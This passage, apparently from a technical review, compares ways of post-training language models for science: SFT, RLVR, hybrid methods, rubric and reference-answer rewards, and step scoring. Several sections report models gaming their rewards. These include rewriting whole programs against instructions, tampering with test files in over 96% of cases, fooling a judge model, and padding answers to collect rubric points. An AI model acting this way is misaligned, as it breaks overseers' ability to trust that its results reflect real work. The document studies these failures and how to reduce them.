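SFT alone beat reinforcement learning alone on both measures for all three models, although the gap in final answers was only 11 to 17 questions out of 200. The comparison is useful because both methods learned from the same chains. SFT used them token by token, while reinforcement learning reduced them to one number per attempt.

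Dariani and colleagues explain the final answers differently. The reward depends only on the tool calls, so reinforcement learning did not teach the models to report what the tools returned. For Llama, adding reinforcement learning after SFT improved the tool calls but lowered the share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%.

An obvious remedy is to score the answer too. The team tried a reward that required each value from the tools to appear exactly in the answer. Models reported 92% of the numbers to within 1%, but only 57% matched exactly, so the reward penalised many acceptable answers. Training also became less stable. A more tolerant check might have worked, but someone still has to notice each missing quality and write a check for it, whereas a good worked solution already includes them all.

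### Solutions first, then rewards

If the two methods teach different things, developers need to decide how to combine them. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, using Qwen2.5-7B and 889,000 mathematics solutions distilled from DeepSeek models. They tested SFT alone, reinforcement learning alone, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and three methods that mix the two in a single stage. Two of the mixed methods are LUFFY and UPT. LUFFY adds a written solution to each group of the model's attempts. UPT switches to imitation whenever the model does badly on a question.

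The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy as computation increased, and took the curve's upper limit as the method's ceiling. SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the highest ceiling, at 78.1, followed by SFT alone at 76.9, reinforcement learning alone at 74.3, and the best mixture at 72.7. Reinforcement learning improved faster at first, reaching about 71.5 when SFT was at 69.8, but it soon levelled off.

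SFT used all 889,000 solutions, while reinforcement learning and the mixtures used a subset of about 37,000 problems. Ding and colleagues justify the difference by saying that those runs stopped improving or became unstable within one pass through the subset. The test also leans towards easy questions, since 1,317 of the 2,157 are school problems from GSM8K. The title of the conference version, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), limits the claim to mathematics.

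The best time to switch to reinforcement learning was when the model's loss on held-out solutions had stopped falling. With a stronger version of reinforcement learning, switching early gave a ceiling of 81.1, while waiting until that point gave 85.7. Once the held-out loss had risen 10% above its minimum, the model had overfitted, and reinforcement learning helped it much less.

Several results in 2025 had suggested that "less is more", meaning that about a thousand well-chosen solutions could be enough. Ding and colleagues tested this with s1K, a collection of 1,000 hard questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On Qwen2.5-7B, s1K produced a score of 73.8 with little more than 1% of the computation that the full set needed to reach the same level. But s1K took the model no further, whereas the full set reached 76.3 and left more room for reinforcement learning to add to it. The effect was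 much larger on Llama-3.2-3B:

| Solutions used for SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| 102,000 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| 889,000 | 67.1% | 70.1% |

Harder problems helped too, but less. With 102,000 solutions, Llama's final accuracy was 56.3% for a hard set and 53.7% for an easy one.

These results strongly support distillation, but no laboratory could pay chemists to write 889,000 solutions. Distillation on this scale needs a teacher model that can already solve the problems. DeepSeek's models could do this in mathematics, but R1 failed at many of ether0's chemistry tasks.

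### How imitation fails

SFT can also make a model worse. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K's reasoning traces, and its average score on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 24.6% to 16.6%. Training on shorter outlines of the solutions gave 16.3%, and following that with RLVR raised the score only to 17.4%. RLVR without SFT left the score almost unchanged, at 24.5%. The team attributes the drop to the small model rigidly copying long solutions because it had too few examples to generalise from.

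Part of the trouble is that the model trains on text unlike its own. During SFT, it learns to predict each token from the teacher's text. In use, it continues its own text, mistakes included. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps, and it has seen no examples of how to continue after a mistake. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on human short stories. Its own stories resembled the originals on the surface but lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops, which they think happened because errors compounded in this way.

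Experts also omit steps. A published synthesis rarely includes the routes that failed, and a chemist who finds a rule obvious may not state it. Dariani and colleagues' reference chains contained only successful tool calls, so a model could not learn to recover from a failed call by imitating them. It could learn this through reinforcement learning, because the tools ran during training and returned real error messages. In one attempt, the model wrote "compound CID" where the tool required "compound_CID", received an error, and repeated the call with the correct name.

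Researchers have responded by using solutions within reinforcement learning, so that the model learns from them without having to copy them word for word.

### Rewarding each step

Deng and colleagues' method, Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL), addresses the problem of overfitting to one path. It splits a solution into steps and turns each into a separate exercise. The model receives the question and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and writes the next step. A program compares that step with the expert's and calculates the reward

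$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where M is the number of characters in matching passages and T is the total length of the two steps. A response in the wrong format scores −1. GRPO then favours the attempts that came closest. The reasoning before the step doesn't affect the score, so the model is free to reach the expert's step in its own way. And since nearly every attempt matches to some degree, the model can learn even when it would never have solved the whole problem.

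However, a reward based on text similarity can score a wrong step above a correct one. Suppose the expert's step in the C₄H₈O₂ solution is "2×4+2=10". If a model writes "2×4+1=9", five characters match. Counted in both strings, that makes 10 of the 15 characters, for a score of 0.67. If a model writes "10=2×4+2", which is correct, five characters again match, but the two strings now total 16 characters, so the score is only 0.63. The problem is less extreme with longer steps, but the reward still favours the expert's wording over an equally good alternative.

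SRL raised the average on the four benchmarks from 24.6% to 27.6%, using the same 1,000 questions on which SFT had been harmful. Adding RLVR afterwards gave 28.3%. Comparing the whole solution without splitting it gave 25.9%, so the division into steps accounts for much of the gain. The margins are small, and R³, an older method that starts the model near the end of a solution and gradually moves the starting point back, scored 26.6%.

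The method needs solutions that divide cleanly into steps, and a model that can already follow instructions well enough to attempt them. A laboratory protocol would probably suit it. Deng and colleagues expect the method to work less well for tasks that depend on holistic intuition.

### Saving solutions for the hardest questions

Ma and colleagues use worked solutions only where their own experiment had found them most useful. Their method, ReLIFT, trains the model with GRPO. When every attempt at a question fails, ReLIFT stores a correct solution from a stronger source, which was DeepSeek-R1 in the experiments. Once the stored solutions fill a batch, the model takes one SFT step on them and returns to GRPO. An extra term in the SFT loss discourages the model from putting too much probability on any one token, so that its later attempts remain varied. As the model improves, there are fewer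 questions on which every attempt fails, so SFT becomes rarer.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.6% with ReLIFT on six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. It averaged 49.0% with SFT alone, 46.9% with reinforcement learning alone, and at best 50.8% with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. ReLIFT used 8,640 solutions, while the SFT run used 46,000. ReLIFT's gain depended on the choice of questions, because filling the SFT batches with easier ones lowered the score to 45.5%. Taking an SFT step after every GRPO step made training collapse, with a final score of 23.8%.

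ReLIFT's lead over the two-stage recipe seems to contradict Ding and colleagues, who found that mixing the methods was worse than using them in sequence. But they did not test ReLIFT, and their SFT stage had about 19 times as many solutions as Ma and colleagues' full set. They also found that one of their mixtures, UPT, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B efficiently, a model with extra mathematical training, but lost that advantage on the general-purpose Qwen model. When Ma and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B, ReLIFT beat SFT and reinforcement learning, but all three scored below Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model.

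Interleaving therefore looks most promising when solutions are scarce and the model already knows the subject fairly well. Solutions are normally scarce in science, but it is harder to find a model that knows the subject well enough. Neither team trained on scientific problems. Ma and colleagues suggest that human experts could write the solutions, since the method needs so few, but they leave that experiment to future work.

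### Rewarding resemblance to good work

Some human examples show good work without explaining how the person did it. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a human programmer's correction but no reasoning. Programmers usually want the smallest change that works. A model trained with RLVR to pass the programs' tests got better at passing them, but it learned to discard the faulty program and write a new one, despite instructions not to. A model trained with SFT made small edits, but these often failed to fix the fault.

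The team's method, VARL, adds a second model called a discriminator. It learns to distinguish human corrections from the first model's and outputs the probability D that a person wrote a given one. The reward multiplies this by the verifier's score:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times D$$

A wrong correction earns 0, however human it looks. For an ideal discriminator,

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

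where ρ and π are the rates at which people and the model produce corrections of a given kind. Suppose that people rewrite the whole program 10% of the time and the model does so 50% of the time. A successful rewrite then earns 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. A successful small edit earns 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, so training favours small edits. The discriminator keeps learning as the model changes, and once the rates match, both kinds earn 0.5.

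VARL raised the share of working corrections from 50% to 65%, close to RLVR's result, while keeping the edits about as small as those people make. In another experiment, the model could pass by tampering with the test file. RLVR after SFT produced a model that cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. With VARL the rate was 1%, even though OpenAI's o4-mini, which produced the demonstrations, cheated in 10% of them. Damani and colleagues suspect that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work. They caution that this won't always happen.

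VARL needs both a verifier and a fair number of demonstrations, and training two competing models can be unstable. Someone also has to choose what the discriminator sees. In the story-writing experiment, a discriminator that saw full stories judged them largely by length, so the team gave it summaries of plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues did not test the method on science, but ether0 is one obvious candidate. Invented words appeared in its reasoning during training because its verifiers checked only the format and the answer, and comparing the reasoning with chemists' writing might have discouraged this.

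### Whether people have to write the solutions

Most of the solutions in these experiments came from other models. Pang and colleagues asked whether human-written solutions are still necessary. Their main task was to decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. Eight annotators wrote reasoning for 10,000 examples, and two financial experts checked it. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on this reasoning, then trained it with RLVR on 100,000 more examples that had only answers.

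| Reasoning used for SFT before RLVR | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.3 |
| 10,000 human examples | 78.4 |
| 1,000 human examples | 77.2 |
| 1,000 human examples, a quarter of them made wrong | 77.7 |

The human reasoning helped, but its quantity and accuracy hardly mattered after RLVR, even though they had mattered before it. On annual reports, the model scored 59.4 after SFT on 10,000 examples and 49.1 after SFT on 1,000, and RLVR then closed most of the gap. Pang and colleagues conclude that SFT mainly taught the model a procedure: find each number, work out what it measures, match the names and dates, and decide.

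They then gave a larger Qwen model a description of that procedure and two human examples, and had it write the reasoning. After SFT on 1,000 of its solutions and the same RLVR stage, the small model scored 83.6 on annual reports, against 83.2 with 10,000 human examples. Training the small model to copy the larger model's ordinary reasoning traces, written without the description, gave 79.4. The methods ranked in the same order on a second task, sorting bank transactions into 62 categories. People still had to define the procedure and supply the answer keys, but they no longer had to write thousands of solutions.

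Pang and colleagues claim this only for tasks where the same procedure can solve every question. They give extracting information from scientific papers as an example, although both of their experiments were in finance. They exclude varied mathematics problems, competitive programming and complex planning, where each question may need a different approach.

That distinction helps explain why 1,000 examples were enough here, while Ding and colleagues kept seeing improvement up to 889,000. A thousand solutions can demonstrate one procedure many times, but they can't cover the range of methods in mathematics. Chemistry has tasks of both kinds. Working out how many rings and double bonds a formula implies takes the same few steps every time, so a chemist could write down the steps and have a model produce examples of them. Planning a synthesis depends on the molecule, so the examples would have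 to come from a person or a model that can already plan one.

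## The case for rubrics and reference answers

A synthesis plan is also hard for a program to check. Chemists can often make a molecule by several routes, and the yields and side reactions that separate a good route from a bad one may only show up in the laboratory. Answers to many questions that ask for a mechanism, an explanation or a hypothesis are similarly hard to check. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled about a million science questions from public collections. No simple rule could check the answers to 54% of them, even after the team had removed open-ended mathematics questions.

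A worked solution is too narrow a target for questions that ask a model to explain a mechanism, because SFT penalises the model for giving the same explanation in a different order or in other words. Supporters of rubrics and reference answers prefer to keep reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own explanation, and to score that explanation another way. A judge model can grade it against a list of criteria or compare it with an expert's answer. Another method needs no judge and measures the probability that the model being trained assigns to the expert's answer.

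### Grading against a rubric

One of the questions in Chen and colleagues' collection, Dr. SCI, is about archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles, dinosaurs and birds. It asks which ancestral traits distinguish them from other reptiles, and what the advantages and disadvantages of those traits are. OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric of 14 criteria for it:

| Type | Weight of each | Number | Example |
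|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | 4 | States that archosaurs have a fully divided, four-chambered heart |
| Important | 0.7 | 4 | Discusses drawbacks, such as the energy a high-pressure heart needs |
| Optional | 0.3 | 2 | Mentions living archosaurs |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | 4 | Claims that crocodilians have a three-chambered heart |

The reward takes four steps to compute:

1. The model in training makes eight attempts, each with a short final answer marked off at the end.
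2. A small judge model, Qwen3-4B, reads the response without its reasoning trace and gives each criterion a 1 or a 0.
3. The same judge compares the final answer with the reference answer and gives it a 1 or a 0.
4. A program takes the weighted average,

$$R = \frac{w_{\text{ans}}\, j_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i\, j_i}{w_{\text{ans}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

where the j's are the judge's decisions and the w's are the weights. The final answer has a weight of 4.

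The 14 criteria have a total weight of 11, so the denominator is 15. Suppose a response meets every Essential criterion and two Important ones, and avoids all four pitfalls (counting an avoided pitfall as a criterion met). It earns 9 points, which gives a reward of 0.87 if the final answer is right and 0.60 if it is wrong. A response with the right answer that meets only two Essential criteria and avoids the pitfalls scores 0.64.

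When Chen and colleagues estimated this question's difficulty, Qwen3-32B failed it in all eight attempts. Even when every attempt fails, a rubric can give higher scores to the better explanations, so GRPO still has a training signal.

Chen and colleagues added the final-answer term because of a problem with the method Gunjal, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which averages the criteria alone. When Chen and colleagues tried that method, the model learned to write at length and collect points on as many criteria as possible, and its average response passed 8,192 tokens within 100 training steps. The new term reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. A response to the archosaur question that meets all 14 criteria but gives the wrong final answer still scores 0.73. The team mentions an optional rule that generally keeps the reward at or below 0.5 unless the final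 answer is right.

### What rubrics added in Dr. SCI

Chen and colleagues removed duplicate questions and any that overlapped with their tests, and discarded 413,000 that Qwen3-32B solved every time. That left 461,000 questions that a rule can check and 545,000 open-ended ones, with an average of 14.5 criteria each.

Training began with SFT on a million solutions by other models, including DeepSeek-R1. The team picked them for variety, repeatedly adding the solution with the most new word sequences. Reinforcement learning then started with questions that Qwen3-32B had solved six or seven times out of eight. Once the model in training solved a question more than 90% of the time, the software replaced that question with the easiest one still in reserve.

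The main tests were GPQA-diamond and GPQA-general. GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and GPQA-general is the team's version without the answer options.

| Model | GPQA-diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, the starting point | 36.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, as its developer trained it to reason | 55.9% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 60.0% | 25.8% |
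| Dr. SCI, SFT only | 59.2% | 26.3% |
| Dr. SCI, SFT then rule-checked questions | 62.5% | 32.8% |
| Dr. SCI, full training with rubrics | 63.2% | 32.4% |

A four-billion-parameter model beat o1-mini, which is a strong result, but most of its improvement came from imitating other models' solutions. Rubrics made little visible difference to the final scores. Reinforcement learning on 100,000 rule-checked questions did about as well as the full recipe, even on the open-ended test. The two runs also used different questions and trained for different lengths of time, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics.

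A smaller experiment comes closer. Chen and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on 50,000 solutions and trained copies of it with different rewards, using 100,000 questions for each except the last:

| Reward | GPQA-diamond | GPQA-general |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 16.3% |
| Judge's verdict of right or wrong | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Rubric criteria only | 48.7% | 18.7% |
| Rubric and final answer | 50.8% | 23.6% |
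| Rule-based check | 52.4% | 20.8% |
| Rules and rubrics, on 153,000 questions | 54.2% | 24.9% |

Training on the judge's plain verdict made the model worse, because it learned to fool the judge. Rubrics with a final-answer check helped more than rules on open-ended questions and less on multiple-choice ones, as supporters of rubrics would predict. However, what seems to be the same starting model scores 16.3% on GPQA-general in this comparison and 24.6% in the paper's SFT experiments. The starting score is therefore uncertain by about eight points, which makes the rubrics' 2.8-point lead over rules hard to rely on.

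### Comparing an answer with a reference

Some scientific answers are precise but can be written in many ways. The answer to a physics problem might be an equation, a matrix or a piecewise function. Rule-based checkers often fail to match equivalent expressions. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) found that math-verify, a widely used checker, rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni, because of the order of the symbols and the way the reference typeset the i.

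An alternative to rule-based checkers such as math-verify is to give a judge model the question, the reference answer and the attempt, and ask whether the two answers are equivalent. In 168 cases where math-verify and o3, acting as the judge, disagreed, human annotators sided with o3 94% of the time. Because the sample includes only disagreements, it can't show how often both were wrong.

The team used such a judge to train models on the Principia Collection, a set of 248,748 problems in mathematics and physics. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated each problem from a list of research topics and attempted it eight times. The team kept the problem if at least five answers agreed, and used the majority answer as the reference instead of one written by an expert. The majority answer can still be wrong, since the model can repeat the same mistake across attempts.

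Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these problems with GRPO and tested it on PrincipiaBench, a separate set of problems with answers of the same kinds. The choice of verifier made a large difference:

| Verifier during training | PrincipiaBench |
|---|---|
| No training | 11.3% |
| math-verify | 14.9% |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to match answers | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 29.7% |

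For comparison, the developer's own version of Qwen3-4B scored 27.3% without a reasoning trace, and o3 scored 62.9%. When the team trained on competition problems with mostly numerical answers, all three verifiers led to similar scores, between 24.1% and 27.4%. A strong judge is therefore most useful when answers are hard to compare.

The work also supports the complaint that multiple-choice tests overstate a model's ability. On one set of mathematics and engineering questions, removing the options lowered o3's score from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%. Multiple-choice questions were also less effective for training. They raised Qwen3-4B-Base to 29.3% on GPQA-diamond, while training on the same topics with mathematical expressions as answers raised it to 43.6%. Numerical answers did almost as well, at 43.5%, so most of the benefit seems to come from making the model produce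 an answer instead of choosing one. Before training, the model scored 18.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning to finish its answers in the right format.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

A method called VeriFree needs a reference answer but no judge. The model reads a question q and writes its reasoning z. The software then puts the reference answer y* after the reasoning and reads off the probability that the model gives it:

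$$r(z) = \pi(y^* \mid q, z)$$

VeriFree gives a higher reward to reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that when there is only one correct answer, the average reward is the same as with an exact-match checker. If the model gives the reference a probability of 0.6, an exact-match checker would award 1 for 60% of its answers and 0 for the rest. VeriFree awards 0.6 every time, which removes some of the randomness from the reward.

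The gradient of the expected reward shows how the method combines reinforcement learning with imitation:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(y^* \mid q, z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid q) + \nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid q, z)\big)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets reinforces the model's own reasoning. The second is the SFT gradient on the reference answer, with more weight when the reasoning already makes that answer likely.

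VeriFree's reward gives no credit for correct answers that differ from the reference. Suppose the reference is "ethyl acetate", and a model gives that answer a probability of 0.5 and "ethyl ethanoate", another name for the same compound, 0.4. The model would be right 90% of the time, but its reward would be 0.5. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree helped only slightly.

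Long answers are harder still, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. A 20-token explanation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a probability of only 0.01. A related method, RLPR, uses the mean token probability instead, which would be 0.8. If one of those tokens had a probability of 0.01, the mean would fall only to 0.76. This small drop is reasonable if the token is an unusual choice of word, but not if it changes "increases" to "decreases".

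Even so, mean probability can separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, it scored a right response higher than a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based verifier and 69% for a model-based one. Chen and colleagues' tests also suggest that removing the verifier does little harm to performance. A VeriFree version of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 42.4% on GPQA-diamond and 16.7% on GPQA-general. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on the same question collection with a verifier model, scored 42.9% and 15.3%. Both scored well below Dr. SCI, which had far more data and began with SFT.

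### Learning from a few thousand answers

Experts can supply only a limited number of reference answers. *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) aims to train with few of them by having one model both solve problems and propose ways of checking the solutions. For a question about a separation column, one proposed check was a broad review of each step, and another was to recalculate the column stage by stage. A solution that called for six stages, when the reference answer was seven, passed the review but failed the recalculation.

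In the first phase, the model trains on 4,000 questions with reference answers. It writes several solutions and several checks for each question, and a larger model, Qwen3-235B, applies every check to every solution. Solutions earn a reward for matching the reference. A check that passes all the correct solutions earns a reward equal to the share of wrong ones it rejects. If a check rejects any correct solution, its reward is negative.

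The second phase uses up to 30,000 questions without answers. A solution's reward is the share of checks that it passes. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing checks that any solution would pass, such as whether the answer has the right format. To discourage this, He and colleagues convert each check into a vector that represents its meaning, and reward checks that stay on topic but differ from one another.

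The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 61.6% to 62.6% on GPQA-diamond after the first phase and to 65.7% after the second, a total gain of eight questions out of 198. It rose from 63.2% to 64.3% on MMLU-Pro, a much larger test, and from 31.8% to 33.1% on undergraduate physics. The labelled questions were important, because the GPQA-diamond score fell to 58.1% when the team skipped the first phase. The method lowered the score of a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 81.3% to 79.3%. He and colleagues suspect that many of the training questions were too easy for it.

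### Scoring each step

All these methods can still reward a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, such as the hydrogen miscount that happens to lead to ethyl acetate. A process reward model addresses this by scoring each step. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built one for scientific problems that require web searches or Python calculations.

The dataset contains 17,818 solutions by other models, with 86,314 steps in total. If a tool call crashed or returned nothing, the step was automatically labelled wrong. For each remaining step, a model continued from that step to a final answer several times, and the step was labelled right if enough of those continuations reached the known answer. An additional judge checked whether the original model had chosen a suitable tool, called it correctly and interpreted the result correctly. This method requires reference answers,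 but nobody has to mark the steps by hand.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on these labels to produce the step scores, then used the scores as rewards. Their main comparison was with an outcome reward model trained on the same data to judge only the final result.

| Reward | Biology protocols | Chemistry | Molecules and proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 61.0 | 60.1 | 37.5 |
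| General-purpose reward model | 66.3 | 63.0 | 39.5 |
| Outcome reward model | 68.7 | 65.2 | 40.2 |
| Sci-PRM | 69.6 | 68.9 | 54.6 |

The step scores helped on all three tests, but the 14-point lead comes from Mol-Instructions, a benchmark that also supplied some of the training problems for the reward model, Sci-PRM. Those problems were separate from the test questions but of the same kind. The other two leads are 0.9 and 3.7 points. The comparison also doesn't show that step scores beat an exact check on the final answer, because the outcome scores came from a learned model that can be wrong.

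Speed is a clearer advantage. When Zhao and colleagues tested ways to judge tool-using steps about molecules and proteins, running the tools took an average of 283 seconds per case, mostly because of calls to outside databases, and was 86% accurate. Sci-PRM took 0.76 seconds and was 76% accurate. It may still be the better choice when training needs hundreds of thousands of scores, although about one in four of its judgements would be wrong.

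### How far to trust the judge

Other judges make mistakes too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, on science rubrics the weak judge wrongly credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4% of met ones. On medical rubrics, the rates were 10.3% and 6.8%.

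Mahmoud and colleagues found patterns in the science errors that a model can exploit. The weak judge tended to give full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, or when it implied something it should have stated. If the errors were random, they would shrink the difference between a good response and a bad one by about a quarter (0.198 + 0.044 = 0.242), and training would mostly just be slower.

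Chen and colleagues' final-answer check limits the harm from a lenient judge, since a response can't earn full marks on the criteria alone. Specific criteria also seem to make judging easier. When He and colleagues let Qwen3-235B decide directly whether solutions were right, instead of applying the proposed checks, Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-diamond fell below its starting point. The developers of ChemCrow, an early chemistry agent, similarly reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) recount in *Autonomous Research Agents*.

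However, a better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a model with a strong judge, but other judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the original model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had improved on the rubric's criteria but had become worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

The archosaur rubric shows how a mistake in the question can carry over into the reward. A trait that sets archosaurs apart from other reptiles is normally a derived trait of the group, not an ancestral one. But one of the Essential criteria requires the response to explain why the traits are ancestral. A model that correctly objected to the question could lose that point, however carefully the judge applied the rubric.

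Expert reference answers can make rubrics better. Gupta and Joshi report that models trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical test, compared with 32.0 when the rubric writer had no reference. This suggests that rubrics reduce the need for experts less than they seem to, because someone who knows the subject still has to supply the facts behind the criteria.

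Earlier results on science were also discouraging. Chen and colleagues report that Rubric Anchors, a large rubric-based system from 2025, barely improved general ability and lowered scores on tests including GPQA-diamond. In their experience, rubric training works poorly for science when the reward does too little to enforce a correct final answer. Their own reward, which combines a rubric with a final-answer check, raised the GPQA-diamond score from 47.5% to 50.8%, so rubric training doesn't always lower it.

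The hardest cases are hypotheses and research plans, where there may be no correct answer to check against. Human ratings were a poor training signal for FutureHouse because raters overlooked how much a hypothesis would matter if it were true. A rubric could include that criterion, but a judge would still have to predict how much the hypothesis would matter. White told Latent Space that the group switched to feedback from later in the research process. Its software now records which discoveries users click on or download, and credits the hypotheses that led to them. This measures interest in a result instead of the wording of a proposal, though a user can download a finding that later turns out to be false.

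## How much data and expert labour each method needs

Worked solutions require expert time for every item, whereas a verifier requires it once for each type of task and can then mark as many attempts as the developers can generate. Narayanan and colleagues count nine verifiers for ether0's 640,730 questions, or about 71,000 questions per verifier.

Nobody had to write those questions one at a time either. To make a question about molecular formulas, a program can take a known molecule from a database, work out its formula and insert the formula into one of ten sentence templates. But the databases contain the results of years of laboratory work, and there are few questions on topics where chemists have made few measurements. ether0's training set has 74,990 questions on completing a SMILES string, but only 342 on lethal doses, 336 on acidity and 23 on photoswitches, molecules that change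 shape under light. The measurements for those last three tasks are expensive, but the verifier is trivial to write because it only compares the model's choice with the stored answer.

RLVR also needs much more compute than SFT, and most of that compute is wasted if the questions are too hard or too easy for the model.

### How often a group of attempts is useful

GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some succeed and others fail. Suppose the model solves a question with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G, and all G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group is informative is whatever remains:

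$$P(\text{informative}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The formula treats success and failure alike, so a question the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

Larger groups are more often informative, but they don't reduce the number of attempts needed on hard questions. When the success rate p is small, a group of G attempts has a chance of about G × p of being informative, so the model has to make about 1/p attempts for each informative group, whatever the group size. At a success rate of 0.1%, that is about 1,000 attempts.

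ether0's training shows how much this matters in practice, since up to 90% of the groups in a batch gave no signal. With four attempts per question, the formula gives 90% if the model solves every question 2.6% of the time, or 97.4% of the time. A real batch mixes questions that are too hard with others that are too easy, so the average success rate is a poor guide to how useful a dataset will be. If a model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, its average is 50% and it learns nothing.

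### Keeping the useful questions

One method, DAPO, discards the uninformative groups and samples more questions until the batch is full. If a share f of the groups is uninformative, this takes about 1/(1 − f) times as many attempts, or ten times as many when f is 90%.

Narayanan and colleagues avoided that burden by keeping a pool of recently informative questions, which they call a curriculum buffer. At each training step, the software draws a fixed fraction ε of the batch from the buffer and the rest from the full dataset. A question from the dataset enters the buffer if the model's attempts at it receive different scores, and leaves once all the attempts in a later batch receive the same score.

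The buffer runs dry if questions leave faster than they enter. Let f_D be the share of uninformative groups among questions from the dataset, and f_B the share among questions from the buffer. Each step removes a fraction ε f_B of a batch from the buffer and adds (1 − ε)(1 − f_D), so the buffer lasts only if

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1 - f_D}{1 - f_D + f_B}$$

If f_D is 90% and f_B is 50%, at most a sixth of each batch can come from the buffer, which raises the share of informative groups only from 10% to 17%. To take more of each batch from the buffer, the team filled it in advance with questions that had produced mixed results in earlier experiments. If half of each batch came from the buffer, 30% of groups in this example would be informative until the prefilled questions ran out. The team had already used the computing needed to identify these questions when it ran the earlier experiments.

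### Questions from papers and textbooks

Chemistry databases suit this approach because each row describes a molecule or a reaction, but much of what biologists know is in the prose of research papers. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn 77,700 research articles into 345,000 questions with answers. Most are multiple-choice, and a program can mark nearly all of them by exact match.

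Hsu and colleagues drew their questions from papers because the topics in existing question sets don't match current biology research. They compared three such sets with articles published between 2020 and 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Computational biology accounts for 45% of the articles but under 1% of the biology questions in TextbookReasoning, a set drawn from university textbooks. Botany accounts for 0.6% of the articles but 16% of the textbook questions. To bring their own questions closer to current research, the team removed those on over-represented topics. The version that matched PubMed most closely kept 126,700 questions, 37% of the total.

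The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five biology tests after training on biology questions from each set. Each run used about 50,000 questions, except the one on Nvidia's Nemotron-Science-v1, which used about 29,000.

| Training questions | Source | Method | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.7% |
| NaturalReasoning | Web pages | SFT | 33.5% |
| TextbookReasoning | Textbooks | SFT | 36.3% |
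| BioAlchemy | Research papers | SFT | 36.2% |
| Nemotron-Science-v1 | Written by language models | RLVR | 39.2% |
| BioAlchemy | Research papers | RLVR | 40.4% |

On the same BioAlchemy questions, RLVR beat SFT by 4.2 points. About two-thirds of that lead comes from the biology part of GPQA-diamond, which has only 19 questions, so that share depends heavily on two or three of them. RLVR also did better on three practical tests, covering laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and cloning, but slightly worse on questions about medical abstracts. The SFT solutions came from Llama-3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been trained to reason. A stronger teacher might have narrowed the gap.

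The benefit of using research papers is also uncertain. Nemotron-Science-v1 did almost as well with fewer questions, none of them based on papers, and the margins of error for the two runs overlap. The effect of topic was a little clearer. When the team trained on 50,000 BioAlchemy questions that matched PubMed's topics more closely, the average rose to 41.8%. Training on 150,000 questions with the looser match gave 42.8%, only one point more.

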